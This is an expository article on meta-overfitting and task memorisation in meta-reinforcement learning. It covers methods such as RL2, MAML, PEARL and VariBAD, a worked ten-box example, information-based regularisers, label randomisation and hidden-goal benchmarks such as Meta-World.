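# Meta-overfitting and task memorisation in meta-reinforcement learning

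## What meta-reinforcement learning is and how an agent can succeed without learning to adapt

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is typically a neural network that chooses actions in some environment. It may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to master even a simple navigation problem, and it usually starts from nothing on the next one. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead trains the agent on many related problems so that it can learn a new one within a few attempts. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, and learning each one from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous, so the developer trains the robot in many kitchens and relies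 on it to adapt to the next. Most of the research dates from after 2016. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace it from two early methods, RL² and MAML, to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

An agent can score well throughout this training without learning to adapt. It may have stored the answers to the training problems, or learned only to recognise which of them it is facing. Either way, it can fail on a really new problem.

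### Tasks and the two loops of learning

A task is one environment with its own rewards and dynamics. Formally it is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Beck and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $T$ is the length of an episode, one attempt from start to finish. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode $\tau$ is its discounted sum of rewards, $G(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The tasks in a meta-RL problem usually share their states and actions and differ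 in rewards, dynamics or starting states. The task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ gives the probability of each task.

Learning then happens at two levels. The inner loop is adaptation within one task: a function $f_\theta$ takes the context $\mathcal{D}$ (the states, actions and rewards experienced in this task so far) and produces the policy for what comes next. The outer loop runs across tasks and adjusts $\theta$, so that the inner loop produces better policies. The agent spends a trial of $H$ episodes, $\tau_0$ to $\tau_{H-1}$, in each task, and the outer loop maximises

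$$J(\theta) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathcal{M}}\;\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau_k) \mid \mathcal{M}, \theta\,\big].$$

The objective is the total return from episode $K$ onwards in a trial, averaged over trials and tasks. With $K=0$, every episode counts. A larger $K$ lets the agent explore in early episodes whose returns are not counted. Meta-training is the phase in which the outer loop changes $\theta$, and meta-test is the phase in which the agent meets new tasks with $\theta$ fixed.

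This formula does not require the agent to change its behaviour during a trial. Training rewards adaptation only to the extent that it raises the return on the training tasks.

### Four ways to adapt

RL² puts the whole inner loop into the memory of a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers (its hidden state) from one time step to the next. In the version by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), the network receives the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights on the return of the whole trial. At meta-test, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. On slot-machine problems ("bandits") with ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected an average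 total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a method that theorists derived by hand. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected less than the approximation, 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues reason that the agent must act on its belief about which task it is in "as long as different strategies are required for different MDPs", a condition that fails when one strategy works for every task.

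MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) uses ordinary gradient learning as the inner loop and an outer loop to find good starting weights for it. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), a policy with starting weights $\theta$ collects a few episodes in task $i$, then takes a gradient step on the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, which in reinforcement learning is the negative return: $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$. The adapted policy collects fresh episodes, and the outer loop changes $\theta$ to minimise $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$, the loss after the step. Since the inner loop is itself a learning algorithm, it can in principle keep improving on tasks unlike any in training. However, according to Beck and colleagues, it needs whole episodes before each step and relies on a noisy gradient. If the starting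 weights already solve every training task, there is also almost nothing left for the step to improve.

PEARL separates inferring the task from acting in it. Its context encoder, the network that compresses the context into a description of the task, turns each transition into a Gaussian distribution over a task vector $z$. The product of these distributions is the agent's current estimate of the task, which doesn't depend on the order of the transitions. On a new task, the agent draws a $z$ from its prior, acts on it for a whole episode, adds the experience to the context and draws again from the updated estimate. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, train the policy on a large store of old experience but give the encoder only recent experience, which is more like what the agent will gather at meta-test.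 They also penalise $z$ for carrying unnecessary information about the context, partly to limit overfitting to the training tasks.

VariBAD also infers a task vector, but its policy receives the belief itself (its mean and spread), updated at every time step, rather than a single guess drawn from it. During meta-training, a second network, the decoder, uses this belief to predict the states and rewards of the entire trial, including future ones. This encourages the belief to cover places the agent has not yet visited. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. An agent that guesses a goal, walks there and guesses again wastes steps on cells it has already crossed, and needs six episodes to match an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD searches the grid systematically, predicts no reward for the cells it has visited,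 and matches the informed agent by the third episode.

### Why the best agent holds a belief shaped by its training tasks

VariBAD has a belief because its designers built one in. RL² has no such component, yet a fully trained RL² agent should behave as if it had one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the argument, which is easiest to follow for pure prediction. Let training draw task $m$ with probability $P(m)$, let the task generate a sequence of observations $x$, and let the network assign that sequence the probability $\pi(x)$. The average loss is

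$$-\sum_m P(m)\sum_x P(x|m)\log\pi(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_m P(m)P(x|m).$$

The network never sees $m$, so the tasks blur into the mixture $P(x)$, and the loss is lowest when $\pi = P$. Predicting the next observation from this mixture means

$$\pi(x_t|x_{<t}) = \sum_m P(m|x_{<t})\,P(x_t|m,x_{<t}),$$

which is Bayes' rule at work: each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable the observations so far have made it. The starting weights are the $P(m)$, the frequencies with which training served up each task. With rewards and actions the mathematics is harder, but the solution has the same form. The best policy weighs the tasks that are still possible and explores exactly as far as exploring pays. Such an agent is called Bayes-optimal.

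Real networks come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in small cases. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal solutions they could compute. The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum, and the Bayesian agent's internal states could stand in for the network's. The reverse mapping was less exact, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant detail such as the order of coin tosses. Mikulik and colleagues limit the claim to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it.

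A second limit, which matters more for new tasks, is that Ortega and colleagues assume the true task is one of those the agent considers possible. A developer may want the agent to handle every kitchen in the world, but if the training set holds forty kitchens, an agent that is optimal for the training objective has beliefs over only those forty. For this reason, Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on tasks from outside the training distribution the inference will be wrong and the policy will respond poorly to beliefs that didn't occur in training. The network's behaviour then depends on how it happens to generalise, which the optimality argument doesn't predict.

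### Three outcomes, and ten boxes

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, sort trained systems by whether they improve with experience of the current task and whether they cope with tasks they have not seen. Three of their categories, which they observed in image classification as they raised the number of training tasks, carry over to meta-RL. In task memorisation, the agent solves the training tasks from what its weights store, without using the context, and fails on others. In task identification, it uses the context, but only to pick out which known task this is. In general learning, it uses the context to improve on tasks unlike those in training as well. (The fourth category, zero-shot generalisation, covers systems that do well on unseen tasks at once, with no experience of them.)

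A small example shows how these come apart. A prize worth 10 lies in one of ten boxes, and opening a box costs 1. The prize stays put for a trial of two episodes. In training it is only ever in boxes 1 to 4, equally often in each, and the colour of the wall reveals which. Consider three agents:

- The colour reader opens the box that the colour indicates, and no other.
- The narrow searcher ignores the colour, opens boxes 1 to 4 in order until it finds the prize, and remembers where it was. If all four are empty, it gives up.
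- The wide searcher does the same, except that after box 4 it goes on to box 5 and beyond.

In training, the colour reader earns $10-1=9$ in both episodes. The searchers open $(1+2+3+4)/4=2.5$ boxes on average in the first episode, so they earn $10-2.5=7.5$. In the second, they go straight to the right box and earn 9. The colour reader's total is therefore 18 against the searchers' 16.5, so training favours the colour reader. In longer trials it would still finish 1.5 ahead, though its average advantage per episode would be smaller.

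Now the prize is in box 7, and the wall colour is chosen at random from the four. The colour reader opens one wrong box and the narrow searcher opens four. Only the wide searcher finds the prize. It does so on its seventh opening, for a return of 3, and earns 9 in the second episode. The table gives average returns for the first and second episodes, with an intermediate test in the third column.

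| Agent | Training tasks | Prize in boxes 1–4, random colour | Prize in box 7, random colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reader | 9, then 9 | 1.5, then 1.5 | −1, then −1 |
| Narrow searcher | 7.5, then 9 | 7.5, then 9 | −4, then −4 |
| Wide searcher | 7.5, then 9 | 7.5, then 9 | 3, then 9 |

The colour reader is a case of task memorisation. It acts on its current observation, using a link from colour to box that is stored in its weights. The colour is a spurious cue, a feature that reveals the task during meta-training but not at meta-test. During training, the colour reveals the task before the agent opens a box, so the colour reader is Bayes-optimal for those tasks and its memorisation is not a failure of optimisation.

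The two searchers are harder to tell apart. Training return cannot distinguish them, because in every training trial they open the same boxes in the same order and receive the same rewards. They differ only in what they do after four empty boxes, which never happens in training. Further training on these tasks would not push one towards the other. Which one a developer ends up with depends on other factors, such as the architecture, the initial weights, regularisation or a wider set of tasks.

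The same point follows from Bayes' rule. Without the colour, an agent with the training distribution as its prior gives boxes 1 to 4 a probability of 1/4 each and the other six boxes zero. After one empty box, the remaining three each have a probability of 1/3. After four, the posterior is undefined, because the rule gives zero divided by zero. Suppose instead that the prior gives boxes 5 to 10 a small total probability $\varepsilon$, shared equally. After four empty boxes, each of these six has a probability of exactly 1/6, however small $\varepsilon$ was. Finding the prize then takes 3.5 more openings on average, which is clearly worthwhile for a prize of 10. So a very small prior probability on other tasks is enough to turn the narrow searcher into the wide one, provided the agent actually carries out the inference.

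### Tests that tell the agents apart

The most direct test is to record the return in each episode, on both training and held-out tasks. Kirsch and colleagues use a version of this test for classification, subtracting the accuracy of the first prediction in a sequence from that of the last. In the box example, a constant return of 9 on the training tasks suggests the colour reader, while a rise from 7.5 to 9 could come from either searcher. The results on box 7 then show which searcher it is.

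An agent that starts at the maximum score has no room to improve, so a flat, high curve on unseen tasks may be zero-shot generalisation, which is not a fault. A lower score on a new task is not necessarily a fault either. The wide searcher drops from 7.5 to 3 in its first episode because the prize is further down the list, but it has fully caught up by the second. The box 7 test changes both the prize's location and the colour's meaning, so a failure there does not show which change caused it. The third column of the table isolates the colour.

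*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) defines "memorisation overfitting" as the case where the examples from the current task have no effect on the model's prediction. Another test checks for this by swapping or removing those examples, which are the agent's context. The experimenter replaces or wipes the hidden state in RL², the task vector in PEARL or the belief in VariBAD. In MAML, the experimenter computes the gradient step from another task's data or skips it. Suppose the prize is in box 3, but after the first episode the experimenter gives the agent the memory of a trial with the prize in box 1. Both searchers then open box 1 first, while the colour reader still goes to box 3. If the experimenter wipes the memory instead, the searchers drop from 9 to an average of 7.5 and the colour reader loses nothing. This test shows whether an agent uses the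 context, but not whether it could do so on an unfamiliar task, so it cannot replace the held-out tasks.

For methods with a separate adaptation step, evaluations should report the return both before and after that step. Deleu and Bengio (2018) found in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that MAML's adaptation step can substantially lower an agent's return, even on some of the tasks it trained on. The usual average over tasks hides this. A good final score is also weak evidence that meta-learning was responsible for it. *Meta-Q-Learning* (2019) reports that TD3-context, a standard algorithm with a context input, was competitive with dedicated meta-RL methods without any meta-training or adaptation step on the new task.

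### Meta-overfitting and ordinary overfitting

Ordinary overfitting happens within one task. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. Held-out pictures of cats and dogs show whether it memorised its training pictures, but not whether it could learn to tell cats from horses. An agent meta-overfits when it does well on the meta-training tasks but much worse on new tasks it was meant to adapt to. Only held-out tasks can reveal this. The relevant sample is the set of training tasks, so an agent that has played ten million episodes with the prize in one of boxes 1 to 4 has a sample of only four.

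Part of this problem is ordinary overfitting at the level of tasks. Rajendran and colleagues describe this as "learner overfitting", where the system uses the context on training tasks but cannot do so on new ones, much like the narrow searcher. They distinguish it from memorisation overfitting, the colour reader's fault, where the system does not use the context at all. Memorisation overfitting can arise when the training tasks are not mutually exclusive, meaning that a single fixed solution can solve them all.

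Researchers use "meta-overfitting" in different ways, and some of the differences are substantive. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) uses it for a gap between meta-training and meta-test loss that widens during training. In its regression experiments, the gap disappeared when the number of training tasks was no longer fixed. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024) uses the term for memorisation, where the model answers new tasks as if it had received no examples. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats uneven adaptation as the sign of meta-overfitting. Policies that already do well on a task still do well after the gradient step, while poor ones stagnate or get worse.

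*Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "meta-overfitting" for a mismatch between the context in training, which comes from stored experience, and the context at meta-test, which comes from the agent's own exploration. Its method, CASTER, cut the resulting loss of performance by up to 75% compared with PEARL. The mismatch can appear even on a task the agent has learned well, because the source of the experience has changed. Adding more training tasks would not necessarily fix it, although that is the obvious remedy for an agent that explores too narrowly.

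## Regression and classification tasks whose inputs reveal the task

Researchers first formally defined the colour reader's fault in supervised learning, where a model labels inputs and takes no actions. In each task, the model receives a few labelled examples, called its context, and then has to label new inputs. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, pointed out that success depended on benchmark design. In image classification, designers usually number the classes afresh for each task, so a dog is class 1 in one task and class 4 in another, and only the examples reveal which. If the numbering stays fixed, a network can memorise it and label every training image without using the examples, but it then has no way to handle a class it has never seen.

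Renumbering makes the tasks mutually exclusive, but it isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task, the medical history is the context and the current symptoms are the input. Nobody can shuffle which drug treats which symptom, so a network could learn to recognise the training patients and ignore their histories.

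Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the labelled examples from a task, $x^*$ a new input, $\hat y^*$ the model's prediction and $\theta$ the weights from meta-training. Complete memorisation means

$$I(\hat y^*;\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,\theta)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the terms after the bar are already known. The equation means that once the input and the weights are known, the examples reveal nothing more about what the model will predict. This doesn't depend on accuracy, and a model that memorises completely may be right on every training task. Zero is the extreme case, and a value above zero shows that the examples affect the prediction, though not that they improve it.

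### Sine waves, rotated objects and handwritten characters

Yin and colleagues built a simple regression problem with an obvious cue. Each task is a sine wave with one of 20 amplitudes between 0.1 and 4, and the model must predict the wave's height at a given point. The input also contains a one-hot code, a row of 19 zeros and a single 1 whose position reveals the amplitude. At meta-test, the amplitude can be any value in the range and the code is random, like the wall colour in the box example.

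Yin and colleagues tested MAML and the conditional neural process (CNP), which uses an encoder to compress the examples into a vector and predicts from that vector and the new input. Both methods solve the problem easily without the code. With the code and five examples per task, MAML's test error was 0.46 and the CNP's was 0.91. Regularising the weights reduced these errors to 0.16 and 0.11. With ten examples, unregularised MAML's error fell to 0.13, while the CNP's was 0.92. This may be because MAML takes a gradient step on the new examples whatever it has memorised, whereas the CNP had not learned to use its encoder's output, so more examples didn't help.

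A problem with images of objects is more realistic because the cue can't be deleted from the input. The input is a greyscale picture of an object on a table, and the label is the object's rotation relative to a canonical pose, a "zero" direction that the picture doesn't show but the examples reveal. With only 50 training objects, a network can learn to recognise each one and store its zero direction in the weights. The model needs the picture to measure the rotation, and any picture that shows the rotation also identifies the object. On 15 new objects, MAML's mean squared error was 5.39 and the CNP's was 8.48. Regularising the weights reduced these to 2.26 and 2.89.

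Training on this problem could produce either a solution that memorised or one that adapted. The memorising solution had the lower training error, so better optimisation would make memorisation more likely. Similarly, the colour reader earned more reward in training than either searcher.

The largest effect was on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each task had 20 classes with one example of each, and every character kept the same label across tasks. MAML labelled 7.8% of images from new classes correctly, where guessing gives 5%, and adding the regulariser raised this to 83.3%. On the training tasks, the unregularised model was already about 99% accurate before its gradient step, while the regularised one was at chance until it had used the examples.

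### A limit on what passes through the network

Yin and colleagues derived two regularisers. One acts on activations, the signals inside the network. It places a noisy layer $z$ between the new input and the prediction, so that $x^*$ can influence $\hat y^*$ directly only through $z$. The aim is to make the prediction depend on $\mathcal{D}$, and the derivation finds a lower bound on that dependence:

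$$\begin{aligned} I(\hat y^*;\mathcal{D}\mid z,\theta) &\ge I(x^*;\hat y^*\mid z,\theta)\\ &= I(x^*;\hat y^*\mid\theta)-I(x^*;z\mid\theta)+I(x^*;z\mid\hat y^*,\theta)\\ &\ge I(x^*;\hat y^*\mid\theta)-I(x^*;z\mid\theta). \end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because, once $z$ is known, the input and the prediction are linked only through the examples, which come from the same task as the input. The equality is the chain rule for mutual information, and the last step drops a non-negative term. If the prediction carries more information about the input than the layer transmits, the excess must have come from the examples.

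The designer therefore wants a prediction that depends strongly on the input and a layer that carries little information about it. The usual training loss already produces that dependence, since a prediction unrelated to the input would be inaccurate. To limit the information in the layer, the designer adds a penalty $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x^*,\theta)\,\|\,r(z))$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the layer's distribution for this input is from a fixed standard Gaussian $r$, and its average is an upper bound on the mutual information $I(x^*;z\mid\theta)$.

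The activation penalty limits what passes through a layer but not what the network computes before it. The earlier layers can identify the object, retrieve its zero direction, compute the answer and pass on only that answer. An orientation to within about eleven degrees takes only five bits, so the penalty is small. The two terms in the bound then cancel, and the guarantee falls to zero. Yin and colleagues hypothesise that this is why the penalty prevented memorisation on the pose problem at some learning rates but not others.

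### A limit on what the weights store

Their other regulariser acts on the place where memorised answers are kept. It treats each weight as a Gaussian random variable with a learned mean and spread, and limits the information that the weights hold about the labels and examples of the $N$ training tasks:

$$I(y^*_{1:N},\mathcal{D}_{1:N};\theta\mid x^*_{1:N})\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\theta|\mathcal{M})\,\|\,r(\theta))\big],$$

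where $\mathcal{M}$ here stands for the whole meta-training dataset and $r$ is again a standard Gaussian. The right-hand side, multiplied by $\beta$, joins the training loss. Sending only the answer forward no longer helps, because a function that maps 50 objects to 50 arbitrary zero directions needs precise weights wherever it sits in the network.

Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, penalises a weight's size but not its precision. For a single weight with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, and weight decay corresponds to the $\mu^2$ term alone. A weight with mean 0.1 and spread 0.01 is small but precise, so its weight decay penalty is 0.005, while the full divergence is 4.1 nats (about six bits). A network can therefore store a good deal of information in small weights with almost no weight decay penalty.

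That is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues also tried Bayes-by-Backprop, which applies the same kind of divergence penalty to all the weights. On the pose problem, this reduced the CNP's error from 8.48 to 7.73, while weight decay reduced it to 6.86 and their own regulariser to 2.89. The difference seems to come mostly from which weights are penalised. Their regulariser penalises only the weights that could produce an answer without the examples, and leaves out those that process the examples or adapt to them. Penalising all the weights makes it harder to memorise but also harder to learn from the context, so it does little to favour the latter.

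The penalty's strength, $\beta$, also matters. If it is too small, memorising remains the easiest way to lower the training loss. If it is too large, the weights drift towards pure noise, and the network can no longer infer the rotation from the picture, however good its examples are. Rajendran and colleagues later tested the CNP with a grid of penalty strengths and amounts of label noise. The errors ranged from 2.46 to 8.26, so a bad setting loses nearly all of the benefit.

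Yin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better results on new tasks, a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this type limit the error on unseen cases by the error on seen ones plus a charge for how far training has moved the weights from a distribution $P$ chosen in advance. With $n$ training tasks, $K$ held-back examples in each and losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

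$$\mathrm{er}\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{er}}+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\theta)\,\|\,P)+\ln\tfrac{n(K+1)}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{er}$ is the expected error on new tasks and $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}$ is the average error on the training tasks. One fraction comes from sampling examples within each task, and the other from sampling tasks from the distribution. Collecting more examples per task shrinks only the $K$ fraction, so it can't make up for having few tasks.

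The bound supports the form of the penalty, since a smaller divergence lowers the right-hand side. But it is a weak guarantee, and most of the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. With 50 tasks, ten held-back examples in each and $\delta=0.05$, the added term is about 1.03 even when the divergence is zero, and an error on this scale cannot exceed 1. The bound also covers only new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and it applies equally to a model that ignores its examples.

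### Randomising the labels

Rajendran and colleagues changed the data instead of the network. For each task, their meta-augmentation draws a random key $\epsilon$ and applies the same change $y'=g(\epsilon,y)$ to the labels of the examples and of the new inputs, leaving the inputs themselves unchanged. Ordinary data augmentation alters the inputs and keeps the labels, for instance by rotating a picture of a dog. This doesn't stop memorisation, because each picture still has one correct label that a network can store.

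Suppose that every task is to label dogs 0 and cats 1. The picture settles the label, so the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty about the label once the picture is known, is zero. Now a coin toss for each task decides whether to swap the two labels. The picture alone leaves one bit of uncertainty, and one labelled example removes it. In general, if the key is independent of the data and no two combinations of key and label give the same result for the same input, then

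$$H(Y'|X)=H(Y|X)+H(\epsilon).$$

To predict well, the model has to recover those $H(\epsilon)$ bits from the examples, because they exist nowhere else.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that higher conditional entropy is not enough. Randomising each picture's label with a separate coin toss would also raise the entropy by one bit, but one dog's label would then not help predict the next dog's. The method works because all the labels in a task share one key. The model must be able to extract the missing information from the examples.

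In classification, the main safeguard against memorisation is the random numbering of classes, which benchmark designers already used. Rajendran and colleagues removed it from Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, then restored it in stages. Their MAML models had to distinguish five classes after seeing one example of each. With fixed groups of five and fixed numbers, accuracy on new classes was 30.2%. Shuffling the numbers within the same groups raised it to 42.7%, and drawing new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Shuffling, which makes the tasks mutually exclusive, therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement, and the greater variety of tasks for the rest. On a small set of photographs of objects held in a robot claw, the corresponding figures were 72.5%, 79.8% and 83.1%.

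Those stages also help distinguish memorisation from learner overfitting. Prototypical Networks classify a new image by comparing it with the examples, so they cannot ignore the examples, and the numbering does not affect them. They scored 32.5% with fixed numbers, 32.5% with shuffled numbers and 37.2% with new groups. Memorised numbers therefore cannot explain their poor score with fixed groups, which improved only when the tasks were more varied. MAML could develop either fault. In two runs on the fixed tasks that differed only in the random seed, one model was accurate on the training tasks before using any examples, while the other needed the examples but still failed on new classes.

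Fixed numbering allows memorisation but does not always cause it. Rajendran and colleagues' MAML models reached 98.1% on new Omniglot characters even with fixed groups and numbers. Yin and colleagues reported only 7.8%, but their tasks were harder, with 20 classes instead of five, and Rajendran and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on held-out validation tasks. Checking held-out tasks during training may be a partial remedy.

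In regression there are no class numbers to shuffle, so Rajendran and colleagues add the same random constant to every label in a task. On the pose problem, this changes which direction is labelled zero. The table gives mean squared errors on new objects. The figures for MAML with weight decay and for both versions of the CNP, all without augmentation, come from Yin and colleagues.

| Method | Original labels | Randomised labels |
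|---|---|---|
| MAML with weight decay | 5.39 | 4.99 |
| MAML without weight decay | 3.74 | 2.34 |
| MAML with random weights, no penalty | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| MAML with random weights and penalty | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.51 |
| CNP with penalty on weights | 2.89 | 2.51 |

The table shows that part of the regulariser's reported advantage came from a weak baseline, since MAML's error fell from 5.39 to 3.74 when Rajendran and colleagues switched off weight decay. They also had trouble reproducing the published 2.26 and got 2.41, possibly because some other setting differed. The regulariser still helps against the better baseline, about as much as randomised labels do. The best result, 1.61, comes from randomised labels and random weights with no information penalty. On the original labels, the penalty mainly makes results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of the error between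 runs from 0.73 to 0.04.

Too much randomness causes underfitting. When Rajendran and colleagues drew the constant from a continuous range, the gap between training and test error in regularised MAML narrowed, but both errors were high. A small gap is therefore not enough to show that a remedy has worked. Regularised MAML performed best with four possible constants, or two bits of key, and plain MAML performed best with two constants.

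Another approach keeps the labels fixed and tries to make the adapted weights differ between tasks. When MAML memorises, its gradient step hardly changes the weights, so the adapted weights are almost identical across tasks. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) rewards the distance between the adapted weights, scaled by how different the tasks are. On Omniglot with 20 classes and fixed labels, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 58.4%, with standard deviations of about 16 and 14 percentage points. Less suitable settings gave accuracies as low as 24.2%.

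The distance between a network's internal summaries of different tasks is also only a proxy for whether it uses the examples. In a recurrent network trained to distinguish ten classes, one version of the penalty made these summaries much more distinct, but accuracy rose only from 11% to 12%, with chance at 10%. A network can evidently store different summaries for different tasks without using them well. Randomised labels avoid this failure because the training loss stays high until the model uses the task information.

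### Hiding the goal from an agent

In reinforcement learning, the observation corresponds to the input, and the experience gathered in the trial corresponds to the labelled examples. Suppose a robot arm has to reach a point to its left in one task and a point to its right in another. If the observation includes the goal's coordinates, one fixed policy solves both tasks by moving towards them. If the goal is hidden, the tasks are mutually exclusive, because the same observation requires opposite movements and only the rewards received so far show which one is correct.

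*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. Each observation has 39 numbers, three of which give the goal's position. In ML1, the simplest meta-RL test, the goal varies within one kind of task and those three numbers are zero, so the agent has to find the goal by trial and error. In MT1, the corresponding multi-task test, the agent sees the goal's position. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division between multi-task RL and meta-RL.

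Current practice is less uniform. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, hide the goal in ML1 but show it in ML10 and ML45, where the agent trains on 10 or 45 kinds of task and is then tested on new ones. In those two tests the agent has to infer only what kind of task it faces. Their agent succeeded in over 50% of attempts on the new kinds, which is evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of task, but not that it can search for a hidden goal. Showing the goal is fine if the agent will also see it in use, but it turns part of the problem into ordinary generalisation, which the score then partly measures.

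Removing the goal from the observation is also not enough if something else in it reveals the task. Yu and colleagues point out that if objects always stood in the same places, an agent could memorise that anything at one location is a door and anything at another is a drawer. They vary the positions to make this less likely. They also warn that a future version with camera images would need special care, for the same reason as the pose problem. The existing format also contains a possible cue, because the numbers reserved for a second object are zero in tasks with only one.

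Mutual exclusivity doesn't prevent learner overfitting either. In ML10, where Yu and colleagues withhold the task's identity, RL² succeeded on 86.9% of training tasks and 35.8% of new ones. MAML had a much smaller gap, with 44.4% on training tasks and 31.6% on new ones, mainly because it did much worse in training.

Randomising labels by adding a constant to all of a task's labels changes the right answer, but this does not carry over to rewards in episodes of fixed length. Adding a constant to every reward there changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same and the agent has nothing new to infer. To make tasks conflict, the designer has to change which actions are best, for example by moving the goal or reassigning what the actions do.

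Exclusivity is also a matter of degree for an agent, because it can often succeed without remembering anything. In the box example, a searcher that forgets everything between episodes still earns 7.5 in each, so memory adds only 1.5 per episode after the first. The incentive to adapt depends on how much reward a fixed search loses.

### An agent has to find its own examples

The supervised remedies depend on the examples containing the missing information. Rajendran and colleagues can guarantee this because they put the key into the labels. But an agent gathers its own context, and if it chooses its actions poorly, that context may contain almost no information about the task, however well the agent uses it. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be in any of 100 cells, and the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the right one. Identifying the goal takes $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits.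 An agent that visits ten cells finds the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise still has 90 candidates, so on average it learns $6.64-0.9\times\log_2 90\approx 0.8$ bits.

The mutual information in Yin and colleagues' definition can therefore be close to zero either because the agent ignores an informative context or because the context contains no information about the task. Penalising the weights addresses only the first problem. The two problems also reinforce each other during training, since exploration helps only if the policy can use what it finds, and the policy can learn to use such information only if exploration has produced some.

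*MetaCURE* (2020) compares its method with PEARL on a navigation problem where the goal is hidden and the agent is rewarded only near it. PEARL explored a small region in each episode because its policy had learned to act on a guess about the task rather than test where the goal might be. MetaCURE, which uses a separate policy for exploration, searched the possible locations and then went to the goal. Short episodes can also limit exploration. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its method succeeded only 44.5% of the time on the pick-and-place version of ML1, even though the reward there gives guidance at every step. This was the best result at the time. The paper suggests that episodes of 150 steps may have left the agent too little time to explore during meta-training.

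## A navigation agent trained on too narrow or too wide a range of goals

Hiding the goal makes navigation tasks mutually exclusive, but the designer still has to choose the range of possible goals. In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on one of the simplest problems in the field, in which a point starts at the origin of a plane and has to reach a goal it cannot observe. At every step it receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the goal, so its rewards help reveal where the goal is. They trained the agent with MAML, which adapts by a gradient step from learned starting weights, and varied only the range of training goals.

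In the standard version, each coordinate of the goal lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Mehta and colleagues also tried limits of ±0.3, ±1 and ±2, with five random seeds for each range. After 200 epochs of meta-training, they took the final policy rather than the best one from training, and adapted it to each test goal with one gradient step. The 81 test goals formed a grid from −2 to 2 in each direction, spaced 0.5 apart.

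| Training range for each coordinate | Seeds that converged | Test goals inside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 81 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 81 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 | 25 of 81 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 | 81 of 81 |

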